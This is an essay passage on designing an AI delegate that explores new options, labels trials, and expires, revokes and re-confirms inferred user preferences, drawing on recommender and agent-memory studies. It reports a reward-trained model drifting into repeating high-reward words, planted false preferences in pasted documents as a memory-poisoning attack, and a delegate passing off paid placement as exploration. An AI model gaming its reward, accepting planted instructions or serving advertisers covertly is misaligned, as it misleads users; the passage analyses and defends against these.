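Hanna's delegate could easily keep a list of the strong candidates it passes over each time it picks a dinner. After a month, it could search that list for cuisines she hasn't had recently. She might find these suggestions fairly tame. On Taobao, a category counted as new if the user hadn't seen it for 15 days, so an old interest could qualify. The gains went mainly to the heaviest users, whose lists were longest.

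Offering near misses also can't correct an error in the profile. If the profile wrongly says that Hanna prefers the aisle, window seats will always score too low to be offered. To test an entry like that, the delegate should offer the opposite of what the profile recommends. The best entries to test are those with weak support, such as a seat preference inferred from two bookings that a colleague made.

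Language models can suggest options further from the profile while keeping some connection to it. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the Chinese shopping app Dewu in which a model first infers the need behind a person's searches, then suggests other products that might meet it. For example, someone who searches for hiking boots may want to spend more time outdoors, and so might like binoculars. The share of novel items rose by 4.62% among the products people saw and by 4.85% among those they clicked. Average viewing time rose by 0.15%, so the novelty at least didn't drive people away.

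In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two models to recommend videos on a Google short-video platform. One proposes topics that are new to a user, and the other, trained on many users' reactions to earlier suggestions, picks the proposals most likely to appeal. The first model makes five times as many proposals as before to give the second more to choose from. Together, the models showed users a larger share of novel topics than any other recommender in the comparison. Their videos also did better on positive playback than those from recommenders designed to serve known tastes.

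The researchers had first trained a single model to propose whatever users would like. After 5,000 training steps, only 2% of its answers were in the required format, down from over 99%, and it kept repeating words that had earned high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys". A delegate that learns only from Hanna's approval could similarly drift towards safe suggestions, so it makes sense to separate searching for new ideas from judging whether she would like them.

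That judgement is still difficult. Researchers use "serendipity" for a find that is both unexpected and welcome, and many estimate it with formulas that combine relevance and novelty. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) compared such formulas with ratings from 11,383 Taobao shoppers and 481 users of the film site MovieLens. The best formula correlated at about 0.05 with the shoppers' ratings and 0.06 with the film ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.12 and 0.15 after seeing five examples. The best result from any method was 0.215, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Newer models may well do better, but a delegate shouldn't assume it knows which surprise Hanna will enjoy.

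Hanna can help by choosing the direction of exploration herself. She could ask for one unfamiliar vegetarian dinner a week, never on a Monday, and for no experiments on work trips. This takes her a minute, and the delegate no longer has to infer how adventurous she is. But she can only ask for kinds of novelty that occur to her. A delegate could base most of its suggestions on her instruction and draw a few from near misses or a language model.

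### Showing, trying and acting unannounced

In all these experiments, people could skip a video or ignore a product, but a delegate that books the wrong hotel has spent Hanna's money and perhaps spoiled her trip. Russo and colleagues draw a similar contrast between online ads and highway billboards. Advertisers can show each website visitor a different ad and learn from every response, but a billboard stays up for months, so a poor one is expensive and they learn little from it.

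Dinners are more like online ads, and hotels are more like billboards. If Hanna likes Georgian food, she can order it dozens of times a year, but finding a hotel she likes in Lisbon helps her only when she goes back. If the delegate applied its one-in-six rule to hotels and she took six trips a year, she would spend about one of them in a hotel chosen as an experiment. None of the platform experiments tested a delegate that spends money, so designers have to reason from these differences.

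The easiest method is to show an alternative beside the usual pick. The delegate could offer Hanna seat 14C on the aisle and seat 14A by the window at the same price, and it would learn more from her answer than it did from ten flights she took without comment. If she takes the aisle and again says nothing, though, she may not have looked at the alternative. The method also takes some of her attention every time, and she can't learn from a description what an unfamiliar dish tastes like.

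Some trials let her experience the alternative and still limit the damage. The delegate could add one small Georgian dish to her usual order, or reserve an unfamiliar hotel with free cancellation until two days before arrival. She can use the cancellation only if she knows that the hotel is a trial and when the deadline is. Even then, it won't help with problems she discovers only after she arrives, such as thin walls.

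If the delegate tries something new without announcing it, it doesn't need Hanna's attention beforehand, and knowing that it's an experiment can't influence her reaction. But she can't tell the experiment from a mistake, and her silence afterwards is very little evidence that she liked it. If the delegate counts silence as a like, one Georgian dinner she doesn't complain about raises the chance of another from 17% to 29%, even if she threw half of it away. Asking for her approval doesn't solve this unless the delegate tells her that the hotel is a trial, because otherwise she will assume that it's the delegate's best guess. Unannounced trials seem reasonable only when a bad result hardly matters and she has agreed to occasional surprises.

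Whichever method it uses, the delegate should record that it made the choice as an experiment. Otherwise the choice will later look like Hanna's own, as her colleague's aisle seats did.

A November 2026 study gives some idea of how people respond when suggestions appear beside their own choices. Oku (2026), in *RecField*, asked 57 people to build a personal film profile by arranging films into groups on a screen, and to mark any that interested them as favourites. The program also showed 29 of them lists of films related to each group, with labels such as "Director: Hayao Miyazaki". The other 28 saw no lists.

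In the main comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the eight questions about how well the whole program supported chance discoveries. When participants rated individual favourites on a five-point scale, those with lists reported a stronger desire to watch them (4.02 against 3.61) and more broadening of their tastes (3.16 against 2.61). Both differences were significant, but Oku's analysis treated up to five ratings from one person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Their favourites were no more unexpected than the other group's.

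Only 14% of the rated favourites in the group with lists came directly from a list. The rest showed a similar advantage over the other group's favourites, so the suggestions may have prompted people to search for films themselves or reconsider ones they already knew. A designer who counts only accepted suggestions would miss this effect. The effect also depends on people choosing for themselves, so Hanna would probably get more of it from seeing an alternative than from having one delivered.

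The lists may have weakened people's sense of steering. People who had them rated the program slightly lower for ease of organising films (3.69 against 3.85) and exploring them (3.59 against 3.81). Neither difference is significant, and ease is only a rough stand-in for a sense of steering. Oku suggests that recommendations may compete with people's feeling that they are organising things their own way, which a larger study could test.

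### Explaining why an option is there

A label can affect how people respond to an unfamiliar option more than the option itself does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, tested this on a YouTube Music shelf of songs new to the listener. The usual version gave stock reasons such as "For Fans of [artist]". In the new version, Google's Gemini model suggested unfamiliar artists and wrote a personal reason for each.

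Over two weeks, engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 28%). Removing only the written reasons eliminated nearly all of that gain, while removing only the new artists made no difference to engagement. But a measure of whether people stayed with their discoveries fell somewhat when either part was removed.

A reason can help Hanna decide whether to risk an unfamiliar dinner, but it might also persuade her to make a poor choice. The model on YouTube Music sometimes invented artists with plausible names, so the researchers had to check every name against a database. They also found invented reasons and suggestions of people who weren't musicians. After they improved the instructions, another Gemini model passed the suggestions for 74.4% of the sampled groups of a listener's tastes, up from 64.8%. A database could confirm that a restaurant exists, but not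 that Hanna would like it because she "enjoys bold flavours".

The delegate should therefore give a reason she can check and show what she would otherwise get. For a Georgian dinner, it could write: "This is outside your usual choices. You've ordered three aubergine dishes this month, and this restaurant is known for them. Your usual Italian order is also available." If the delegate has already placed the order, the label should also show how long she has to cancel.

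This label is longer than "Recommended for you", and Hanna won't want to read one for every grocery item. For small trials, a short mark such as "new to you" would be enough, and she could tap it to see the reason. The mark should mean only that the delegate is exploring, so that she can tell such a pick from its best guess and judge it accordingly.

### Paid placement that looks like exploration

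Exploration also gives a company an excuse to promote businesses that pay it. Suppose one of those businesses is a hotel that ranks 14th for Hanna's trip. If the delegate presents it as the best match, she may notice that it's too far from her meetings, but if it's presented as "something different", she expects a poor match with her profile. That label would be accurate, but it would hide why the delegate chose this hotel over the one ranked 13th.

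Companies that make delegates already have advertisers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can start a conversation with after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. This differs from a dot choosing a sponsored hotel because the person clicks on something they can recognise as an ad. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) describes advertisers as unsure how the new assistants will take in marketing material. Advertisers that can no longer reach Hanna directly will have a reason to try to reach her delegate.

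Labelling every paid option would offer some protection, but Pachal (2026) argues in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* that the harder question is whom the agent serves. This objection applies especially to delegates. A viewer who sees a label on a streaming page can still choose something else, but a delegate that books a sponsored hotel for Hanna has already acted in someone else's interest, and the label only tells her afterwards.

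A stronger protection would hide which businesses pay from the part of the delegate that selects alternatives. Sponsored offers would appear separately, never as exploration. If the delegate selects a paying business on its merits, the label should still mention the payment.

An auditor needs a long record of suggestions to check whether the company keeps to this rule. Suppose businesses that pay make up 10% of the suitable alternatives, and the delegate has made 40 exploratory picks. About four should be from those businesses if payment plays no part and they suit Hanna as well as the others do. Twelve or more would come up by chance only about once in 2,600 such records. The auditor also needs to know which businesses pay and which alternatives the delegate passed over, so the delegate has to store those alternatives along with its picks.

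## Letting inferred preferences expire

Exploration corrects an entry in Hanna's profile only if the delegate tests it. Her profile may hold hundreds of inferred preferences, and the delegate will never test most of them, so a wrong one can last as long as the profile does. Letting entries expire as they age limits how long such errors persist.

### What to store with a preference

Hanna's delegate stored only "prefers aisle seats", which doesn't show how old the guess is or what evidence supports it. Research systems store more. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that tries to distinguish real changes of mind from false claims planted in documents the assistant reads. For each preference, the system records how widely it applies, how lasting it seems, which channel it came through and how confident the system is in it. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues,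 2026) describes a model trained to record each preference with its evidence, scope and status. A delegate could combine these fields as follows.

| Field | What it holds | Hanna's seat entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The preference itself | Aisle seat |
| Source | Who did or said what | A colleague booked two flights; nothing from Hanna |
| Context | Where the preference applies | Work trips |
| Date | When the delegate inferred it, and when the person last supported it | Last spring; never |
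| Confidence | How likely it is to be right | 50% |
| Status | Whether the delegate may act on it | Unconfirmed |

The source field would have prevented the original mistake. The other fields help the delegate decide where to apply a preference and when to drop it.

The measured benefit of such fields is modest. Lu and colleagues trained a second version of HabitusMem that wrote plain bullet points. On multiple-choice tests, the version with fields scored 1.3 percentage points higher when one agent read the memory and 1.9 points higher when another did. The fields made no clear difference on tasks such as ordering a delivery.

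A smaller test of ten invented cases suggests why. In each, a user liked something only when a partner was present and then asked for a suggestion for a day alone. An agent running on Qwen answered all ten correctly with the fields and seven without them. An agent running on DeepSeek got only two right even though every record stated the limit, so storing the context does not ensure that an agent uses it.

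### Deadlines and decay curves

The simplest form of expiry is a deadline. When Hanna asks for mild soups because of a sore throat, the delegate could store "mild food" for ten days. This suits preferences with a foreseeable end, and Hanna can easily understand it. But most preferences have no obvious end date, and it would be odd for the delegate to trust one fully on day 90 and ignore it on day 91.

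Exponential decay gradually lowers confidence in a preference according to c = c0·exp(−γt), where c0 is the initial confidence, t is the number of days since the preference was last supported, and γ is the daily decay rate. Confidence halves every 0.693/γ days. CAPTURE sorts preferences into three layers, each with its own decay rate.

| Layer | Daily rate γ | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 30 days | Example for Hanna |
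|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 69 days | 93% | 74% | Rarely eats meat |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 7 days | 50% | 5% | Wants early flights during a project in Lisbon |
| Transient | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 3% | Almost nothing | Wants mild food for a sore throat |

The system then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network derives from the interaction history, so its actual confidence doesn't follow these curves exactly.

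Hossain and colleagues chose the rates by trying different combinations on simulated conversations. They found some evidence that separate rates help. When they removed the separation between layers, the share of genuine preference changes that the system followed fell by 5.4 percentage points. When they let the network learn the rates itself, all three drifted towards a single value and the share fell by 3.1 points. The experiments don't measure how long real people's tastes last, so a designer shouldn't treat the rates as estimates of that.

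Choosing a decay rate means assuming how often people change their minds. If Hanna had the same small chance of changing her mind every day, exp(−γt) would be the probability that she hadn't yet done so after t days. At γ = 0.01, only about 2.6% of her "stable" preferences would last a year, which is implausible for something like her choice of airline seat.

The fast rate does little harm if Hanna often shows what she wants, as she might with food. But she takes only six trips a year, and confidence in a seat preference would fall by nearly half in the two months between trips. For preferences like this, the designer could lower confidence with each trip instead of each day.

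The formula also needs correcting when the delegate treats confidence as a probability. Suppose the delegate starts out 75% sure that Hanna prefers the aisle. After 69 days, exponential decay lowers this to 37.5%, which would make the window more likely, even though the passage of time alone isn't evidence that she prefers it. An old guess should drift back to what the delegate would have believed without it, here 50%. The corrected formula is 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.5)·exp(−γt), which gives 62.5% after 69 days.

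*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes SSGM, a framework of checks on what an agent may write to its memory and read from it. For SSGM, Lam, Li and colleagues recommend the Weibull function, exp(−(t/η)^κ), which is more flexible than exponential decay because η sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, it is ordinary exponential decay at a rate of 1/η.

With η at 100 days, confidence falls to 37% by day 100 whatever the value of κ. If κ is 0.5, confidence drops to 58% by day 30 but is still at 24% on day 200. This suits guesses that usually prove short-lived but tend to persist if they last the first few weeks, such as one based on a sudden run of Georgian dinners. If κ is 2, confidence is still at 91% on day 30 but falls to 2% by day 200. That would suit a preference that holds steady and then ends, such as large pasta dinners while Hanna trains for a marathon.

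SSGM archives or deletes a memory when its score falls below a fixed threshold, so each curve effectively sets an expiry date. With a threshold of 50%, the memory expires after 48 days if κ is 0.5, 69 days if it is 1 and 83 days if it is 2. The curve's shape before that date matters only if the delegate also uses the score for something else, such as deciding whether a weak preference justifies a higher fare. SSGM is a conceptual design, and Lam and colleagues ran no experiments to compare the curves.

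### When using a preference keeps it alive

Any of these formulas can fail if the delegate restarts the clock at the wrong moments. In SSGM, the clock measures the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory. That makes sense for facts, since a fact the agent often needs is worth keeping. But a delegate retrieves a preference to act on it, so its own actions keep the inferred preference from expiring.

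Suppose Hanna's supermarket runs out of cow's milk one week and she accepts oat milk instead. The delegate infers that she prefers it and orders it every week. At a decay rate of 0.01 per day, confidence falls to exp(−0.07), or 93% of its starting value, before the next order restores it. It never falls lower, even if Hanna pours most of the oat milk away. Without these resets, it would fall to 2.6% after a year.

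Faster decay doesn't solve the problem. If the delegate files "mild food" as transient, with a rate of 0.5, but applies it to dinner every evening, each use resets the clock and confidence never falls below 61%. With a threshold of 50%, Hanna would keep getting mild soups long after her throat had healed. A correct guess that she likes quiet hotel rooms, however, could lapse between trips because the delegate wasn't using it. Resetting the clock on use therefore preserves the guesses that affect Hanna most often, whether or not they are right.

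CAPTURE's expiry timer is better because it runs from the last event that supported the preference. But those events can include the results of the assistant's own tools. If the delegate books an aisle seat and the airline's confirmation counts as support, the delegate's own choice is again renewing the preference.

The fix is to let only the person's own acts or words renew a preference. The delegate would record when it last used the preference separately from when Hanna last supported it, and calculate decay from the second date. She supports the aisle preference if she says she likes aisles, picks one while other seats are visible, or changes a booking to get one. The delegate's purchases, the colleague's bookings, and Hanna's approval of a whole itinerary in which the seat is one detail don't count.

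Hanna's silence shouldn't count as renewing a preference either, because it is weak evidence. The evidence is less clear if she goes through her grocery basket, removes the crackers and leaves the oat milk. She may have decided to keep the milk or may not have noticed it, so a cautious delegate would not renew her preference for it.

The rule also depends on recognising Hanna's own words. Hossain and colleagues simulated users who pasted text from a document into the conversation without realising that someone had planted a false preference in it. A simple filter that accepted everything on the user's channel let 43.6% of these attacks succeed, against 17.5% for CAPTURE. Hanna could cause the same problem without an attacker by forwarding her colleague's email about always sitting on the aisle.

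Across all simulated attacks, the simple filter let 20.0% succeed and followed 74.1% of genuine changes of preference, while CAPTURE let 11.5% succeed and followed 83.5%. CAPTURE lost its security advantage when the attacker could study its trained model, letting 24.7% of attacks succeed compared with 22.1% for the filter, a difference that is not statistically reliable.

Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on rules that use only a claim's source and the time since it was last supported. Let δ measure how different genuine changes and planted claims are on those two features, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Against the best-disguised attack, the share of planted claims a rule accepts and the share of genuine changes it rejects add up to at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.6, the two error rates add up to at least 40%. Asking the person can avoid this limit because the answer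 adds new information.

A strict rule for renewing preferences still makes sense. If the delegate misses real evidence for a correct preference, the preference lapses early and Hanna may have to confirm it. But if it accepts misleading evidence for a wrong one, that preference keeps shaping her purchases, and she may never learn why.

### Revoking a preference on new evidence

Expiry is slow by design. If Hanna changes her seat to a window three times in a row, the delegate should respond sooner. This calls for revocation, which means withdrawing a preference because newer evidence contradicts it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a memory system around revocation.

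TEPA stores each observation as a key that identifies its subject, such as "seat on work flights", and a value, such as "aisle". When three observations support the same value, the system creates a candidate entry. It then estimates the entry's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of supporting observations and f the number of contradicting ones. The same rule of succession gave Hanna's delegate its high confidence in the aisle seat. The entry becomes active once the estimate reaches 0.6, and the agent retrieves only active entries.

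Every new observation under that key then adds one to s or f. TEPA revokes the entry if the estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if at least three outcomes are available and the recent success rate is below 0.34. A revoked entry moves to an archive, where people can still inspect it but it no longer influences the agent. Later evidence can reactivate it.

The second test matters a lot for an entry with a long history. Hanna's delegate has counted 12 bookings in favour of the aisle, so the estimate would fall below 0.3 only after 30 contradictions (13/44), which would take five years at six flights a year. If the recent success rate covers the last three flights, two contradictions among them are enough, because 1/3 is below 0.34.

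Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on a simulated agent that had to pick the right tool for a series of tasks. Partway through, the right tool changed without warning. During this full reversal, an agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, succeeded on 21.0% of the tasks. An agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%, so outdated memories were worse than none. TEPA reached 95.0%, and its failures came mostly in the first few tasks after the change, before it had gathered enough contradictions. A version that reset the whole memory after detecting a failure reached 79.6%. Results were almost the same when the agent worked with real files, at 20.3% with append-only memory, 29.8% with no memory and 95.0% with TEPA.

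These tests suit TEPA unusually well because a program supplied the correct key for each observation and every task ended in a clear success or failure. A delegate would have to work out the keys itself, for example by filing Hanna's remark about liking the view under "seat on work flights". When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's score during the reversal fell to 0.777.

The preference results are much less impressive than the tool results. In this test, users' old profiles conflicted with fresh feedback from the current session. After a full reversal, append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory scored 0.837, and TEPA-Full, a version that tries out a new entry on test tasks before activating it, scored 0.872. Over the whole test, TEPA-Full scored 0.910, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory. Revocation therefore kept old preferences from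 doing harm, but the agent would have done about as well with the fresh feedback alone.

Zhou and colleagues understate how far a simpler method, a memory that keeps only the latest value, fell behind using no memory. They compare its score of 0.686 with 0.837 for no memory, but the first number appears to cover the whole test, while the second covers only the reversal. Over the whole test, no memory scored about 0.91.

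The larger problem for Hanna is that revocation requires contradicting evidence. TEPA's agent got feedback on every task, but people who have handed over their choices give little feedback. If Hanna complains about an unwanted aisle seat on one flight in 20, the chance of at least two complaints in any given three flights is under 1%. Expiry doesn't depend on complaints, so it can remove entries that revocation would miss.

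### Changes people mention only indirectly

People also give evidence that something they said earlier is out of date without explicitly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice such evidence. In one example, a user mentions enjoying a daily bike ride to work, and months later asks for help recovering from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that suggests a bike route the next day has failed to infer that the user probably can't ride.

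The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios. In half of them, a single fact changes, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one area of life affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The researchers placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

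Each scenario has three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request that assumes the old fact is still true, such as one for a maintenance plan for a bike the user supposedly rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a week's commuting plan, that the model can answer well only if it applies the new information unprompted.

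Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems tested in spring 2026. It got 55.2% right overall, though its results varied greatly from test to test. GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

| Type of change | Asked directly | Request assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |

Current models are considerably stronger and probably score higher. The gap between the columns remains a useful warning, because a delegate that can explain that Hanna has stopped cycling may still order her new brake pads.

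Dedicated memory systems didn't fix this. Chao and colleagues tested five, all running on the older GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without them. Only LightMem did better, at 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's three closest matches included the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update. LiCoMemory, to which Lam and colleagues attribute the Weibull formula, scored 7.6%. One would expect this, because a decay curve doesn't account for events, such as a broken leg, that make a memory outdated.

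Chao and colleagues then built a prototype, CUPMEM, that checks old memories when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. For each possible conflict, it keeps, retires or replaces the old memory, or marks the matter as unresolved. It also searches memories about related areas of the person's life, so news of an injury leads it to check routines such as commuting.

With the same GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score to 68.0%. Nearly all of its lead over Gemini came from requests that assumed an outdated fact, where it scored 78% and 75%. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. Ordinary requests are the most important test for a delegate, since Hanna will rarely ask whether an entry is still true before the delegate acts on it.

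Removing an entry can be the wrong response to a change like Hanna's broken leg, because she may still love cycling and want to start again in three months. The delegate should suspend the cycling preference until a set date, then find out whether she has recovered.

### Keeping withdrawn preferences on file

If the delegate deletes a preference that has lapsed or that Hanna has withdrawn, such as "prefers aisle seats", but keeps her email, it may find the same two confirmations and infer the preference again. A record marked "withdrawn" would prevent this.

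Lu and colleagues give another reason to keep a record of a retracted preference instead of deleting it. In HabitusMem, a record can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted at the person's request. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture, then later asks for contemporary buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers bring back the modernist preference in different words. The agent rejects all three because the retracted record describes what to avoid. If the memory had deleted the preference, the agent couldn't have recognised the paraphrases.

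The systematic test was less encouraging than this example. In ten cases with a retracted preference, HabitusMem recorded the retraction every time, but of the two agents that read its records, one answered only one case correctly and the other only two. Labeling a preference as not to be used is weak protection when the agent can still read the text.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of leaving outdated information in a model's context. They gave two small models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower ones. Both models answered every question correctly when three of the four statements were unrelated to the question. When an outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors,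 the model gave the outdated answer.

Part of this effect may have arisen because the "current" facts were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, such as a claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models defaulted to the familiar answer. An old seat preference isn't common knowledge and wouldn't have that advantage. Even so, the larger model made nine errors that it hadn't made without the outdated statement, which is a good reason to keep archived preferences out of ordinary retrieval.

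A delegate can still benefit from the archive by consulting it in a separate step. The delegate would plan Hanna's trip from her active preferences only, and a second check would then compare the plan with her withdrawn preferences. Any new preference would go through the same check before the delegate added it to her profile. If the plan included an aisle seat only because the delegate had inferred the old preference again, the check would remove that seat choice.

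Keeping a withdrawn preference can conflict with what the person asked for. If Hanna tells the delegate to forget her aisle preference because it is wrong, she would probably be happy for it to remember the correction. But if she asks it to forget that she bought a pregnancy test, she may want the information gone. As a compromise, some of HabitusMem's records name only the topic the user wants left alone. This reveals less but makes paraphrases harder to catch, and in the architecture example the agent relied on a second record that spelled out the withdrawn preference. The delegate should therefore offer "stop using this" and "erase this" as separate choices.

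The memory controls in Muse and ChatGPT depend on the person noticing a problem. A time limit would also cover entries that Hanna doesn't know about. She could set one for a whole category, such as by telling the delegate to drop any guess about food that she hasn't backed up in three months.

### What happens after a preference expires

Expiry depends only on a preference's age, so it removes correct guesses as readily as wrong ones. Hanna may have wanted the oat milk all along. CUPMEM has a useful status for this situation, "unknown-current", which stops the agent from relying on the old value when it has no settled replacement. The delegate must then choose the milk in some other way.

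A generic default, such as buying the most popular milk or accepting whatever seat the airline assigns, requires no attention from Hanna. This is fine for bin bags, which she is unlikely to care about. For food, it replaces a guess about Hanna with a guess about shoppers in general, and her purchases drift towards what everyone else buys. As with a trial, the delegate has to record that the choice wasn't hers.

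Asking Hanna gives the most reliable answer, but it takes some of her time. It makes sense when a mistake would be expensive, such as booking the wrong kind of hotel, or when only she can settle the matter. The delegate can't ask every time a preference expires. If her profile holds 100 inferred preferences and each one expires after 69 days, she would get about ten questions a week.

Exploration falls between the two. The delegate could send cow's milk one week, labeled as a trial. Her response might also provide the contradicting evidence that revocation lacks. Milk suits such trials as well as dinners do, because it is cheap and she buys it often.

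Some inferred preferences are too risky to replace with a default or test with a trial. If the delegate has inferred from Hanna's orders that she avoids peanuts, it should keep avoiding them after the entry expires, until she says she can eat them. The guess may be wrong, but a few meals without peanuts would do her far less harm than an allergic reaction.

In most other cases, the delegate can wait until the preference next affects a decision. If Hanna's entry on airline seats lapses in March and she doesn't fly until June, the delegate can wait until June to ask about it. By then she may have changed a seat herself or mentioned what she likes, in which case the delegate won't need to ask.

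## Asking again about settled preferences

If Hanna still hasn't shown which seat she likes by June, the delegate has to ask her. Re-confirming this way gives better evidence than silence, but people don't always give the same answer twice, and a badly worded question mostly leads them to repeat the delegate's own guess.

### When to ask and what to show

The easiest trigger to implement for a re-confirmation is a date, such as the day an entry expires or a year after Hanna last answered. But dates have no connection to what is going on in her life.

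A life event can be a better trigger, because it often affects many preferences at once. If Hanna moves in with a partner, her entries on groceries, portion sizes and dinner times all become doubtful, however recent they are. The assistants that Chao and colleagues tested were poor at working out these effects. Asking is easier, because the delegate only has to notice that the move might affect her grocery preferences.

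The delegate can also ask when Hanna does something that doesn't fit her profile. Suppose she changes one seat from 14C on the aisle to 14A by the window. A revocation rule that requires two contradictions in three flights wouldn't apply until she made another such change, which could take months. The delegate could instead ask straight away, "Just for this flight, or would you like window seats from now on?" The question allows for the possibility that she only wanted to sit next to a friend.

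Whatever prompts the delegate to ask, Hanna needs to see what it has guessed, what the guess is based on, and what it has done with the guess. For the aisle seat, it could write: "I've been booking you aisle seats. I guessed this from two bookings in your email last spring, and I've booked ten more since." She can judge from the number of bookings how much depends on her answer. Seeing the evidence also lets her correct the source of a wrong guess as well as the guess itself. If she replies that a colleague made those two bookings, the delegate can check whether it took her hotel preferences from the same emails.

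### Wording the question

"Do you still prefer aisle seats?" is a poor question because yes is the easiest answer, and Hanna can give it without thinking about her last flight. The word "still" also implies that she once preferred the aisle. If she says no, the delegate may record a change of mind when its original guess was wrong.

An open question, such as "Where do you like to sit on a plane?", doesn't reveal the delegate's guess. Hanna might reply that she likes the window by day and the aisle overnight, which the delegate wouldn't have learned from a yes or no. But she has to compose an answer, and the delegate has to interpret it. Choosing between 14A, a window seat, and 14C, an aisle seat, takes less effort. It also keeps the guess hidden, as long as the delegate selects neither seat in advance and doesn't mention what it booked before. This works best when she is booking a flight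 anyway, because her answer also settles which seat to book.

A leading question can make agreement much less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose the delegate is 60% sure that Hanna prefers the aisle. If it asks a neutral question that people answer correctly 90% of the time, the answer "aisle" raises its confidence to 93%. Now suppose it asks whether she still prefers the aisle, and that 98% of people who prefer the aisle say yes, but so do half of those who prefer the window. A yes then raises its confidence to only 75%, while a no leaves a 94% chance that she prefers the window. After asking a leading question, a delegate should therefore trust a no more than a yes.

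Showing the evidence creates a similar problem, because it reveals the answer the delegate expects. The delegate can avoid this by asking first and explaining afterwards. Some people will find that irritating, since people who rate things tend to like seeing their earlier ratings. For a grocery item, the annoyance may not be worth it, and a plain "still want oat milk?" will do.

Surveys are also an unreliable way for designers to find out which wording works. In a small experiment from 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine deciding whether to become organ donors. Of those who could opt in, 42% said they would register, compared with 79% of those who had to answer yes or no. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, repeated the comparison with real decisions. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor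 registry, so participants who chose to register became registered donors. Among the 377 participants who weren't registered at the start, the registration rate was two to four percentage points lower with the yes-or-no question than with a box to tick, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 14 points in this group, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 37 points, the gap in the 2003 experiment.

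In part of the same experiment, showing people a list of the organs they could donate raised registrations by about 12 points, although that result is only borderline significant. The information given with a question may therefore matter more than whether people tick a box or answer yes or no. Kessler and Roth didn't test a leading question like "Do you still prefer aisle seats?", so the case against that wording rests on the reasoning above.

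### How steady people's own answers are

Researchers who simulate individuals with language models need to know how consistently people repeat their own answers, to have a standard for judging the simulation. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later. On questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes, they repeated their first answers about 81% of the time. The simulations matched those first answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often as the participants did.

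Few people change their views on many subjects within two weeks, so most of the mismatches are probably noise. People sometimes misread a question, click carelessly or answer in an unusual mood. If this makes them answer a two-option question wrongly 10% of the time, two answers will agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if their views haven't changed. Many survey questions have more than two options, so the comparison is rough, but it makes 10% a reasonable error rate to work with.

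Ratings on a scale are less steady. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% rated them consistently, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. The researchers scored three simple recommenders against these answers. The one that predicted people would repeat their first rating could rank best or worst, depending on which answers the researchers happened to use.

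A change in a dish's rating from four stars to five rarely matters, because a delegate would order the dish either way. Hanna's delegate should therefore ask questions whose answers would change what it does. "Should I keep ordering this?" is more useful than a request for a rating.

Asking again can still improve a profile built on noisy answers. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (*Rate It Again*, ACM RecSys 2009) used repeated ratings to clean up the data before a recommender learned from it. They found that having users rate an old item again sometimes improved recommendations more than having them rate a new one. By the same logic, a delegate that can ask only one question might do better to check an entry it uses every week than to ask about something new.

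There is a limit to how often asking again works. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), 110 people rated a series of photographs in which five were repeated among many others. Ratings of the repeated photographs became significantly more scattered the fifth time. The paper attributes this to fatigue and suggests that people had begun to answer at random. They had also rated many other photographs by then, so the repetition may not be the only cause. Questions months apart should be less tiring, but a delegate that asks about oat milk five times in a week may get answers that mean little.

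### Reading a changed answer

Suppose Hanna said "aisle" a year ago and says "window" today. She may have changed her mind, or one answer may have been a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation as its share of all the cases in which the two answers differ.

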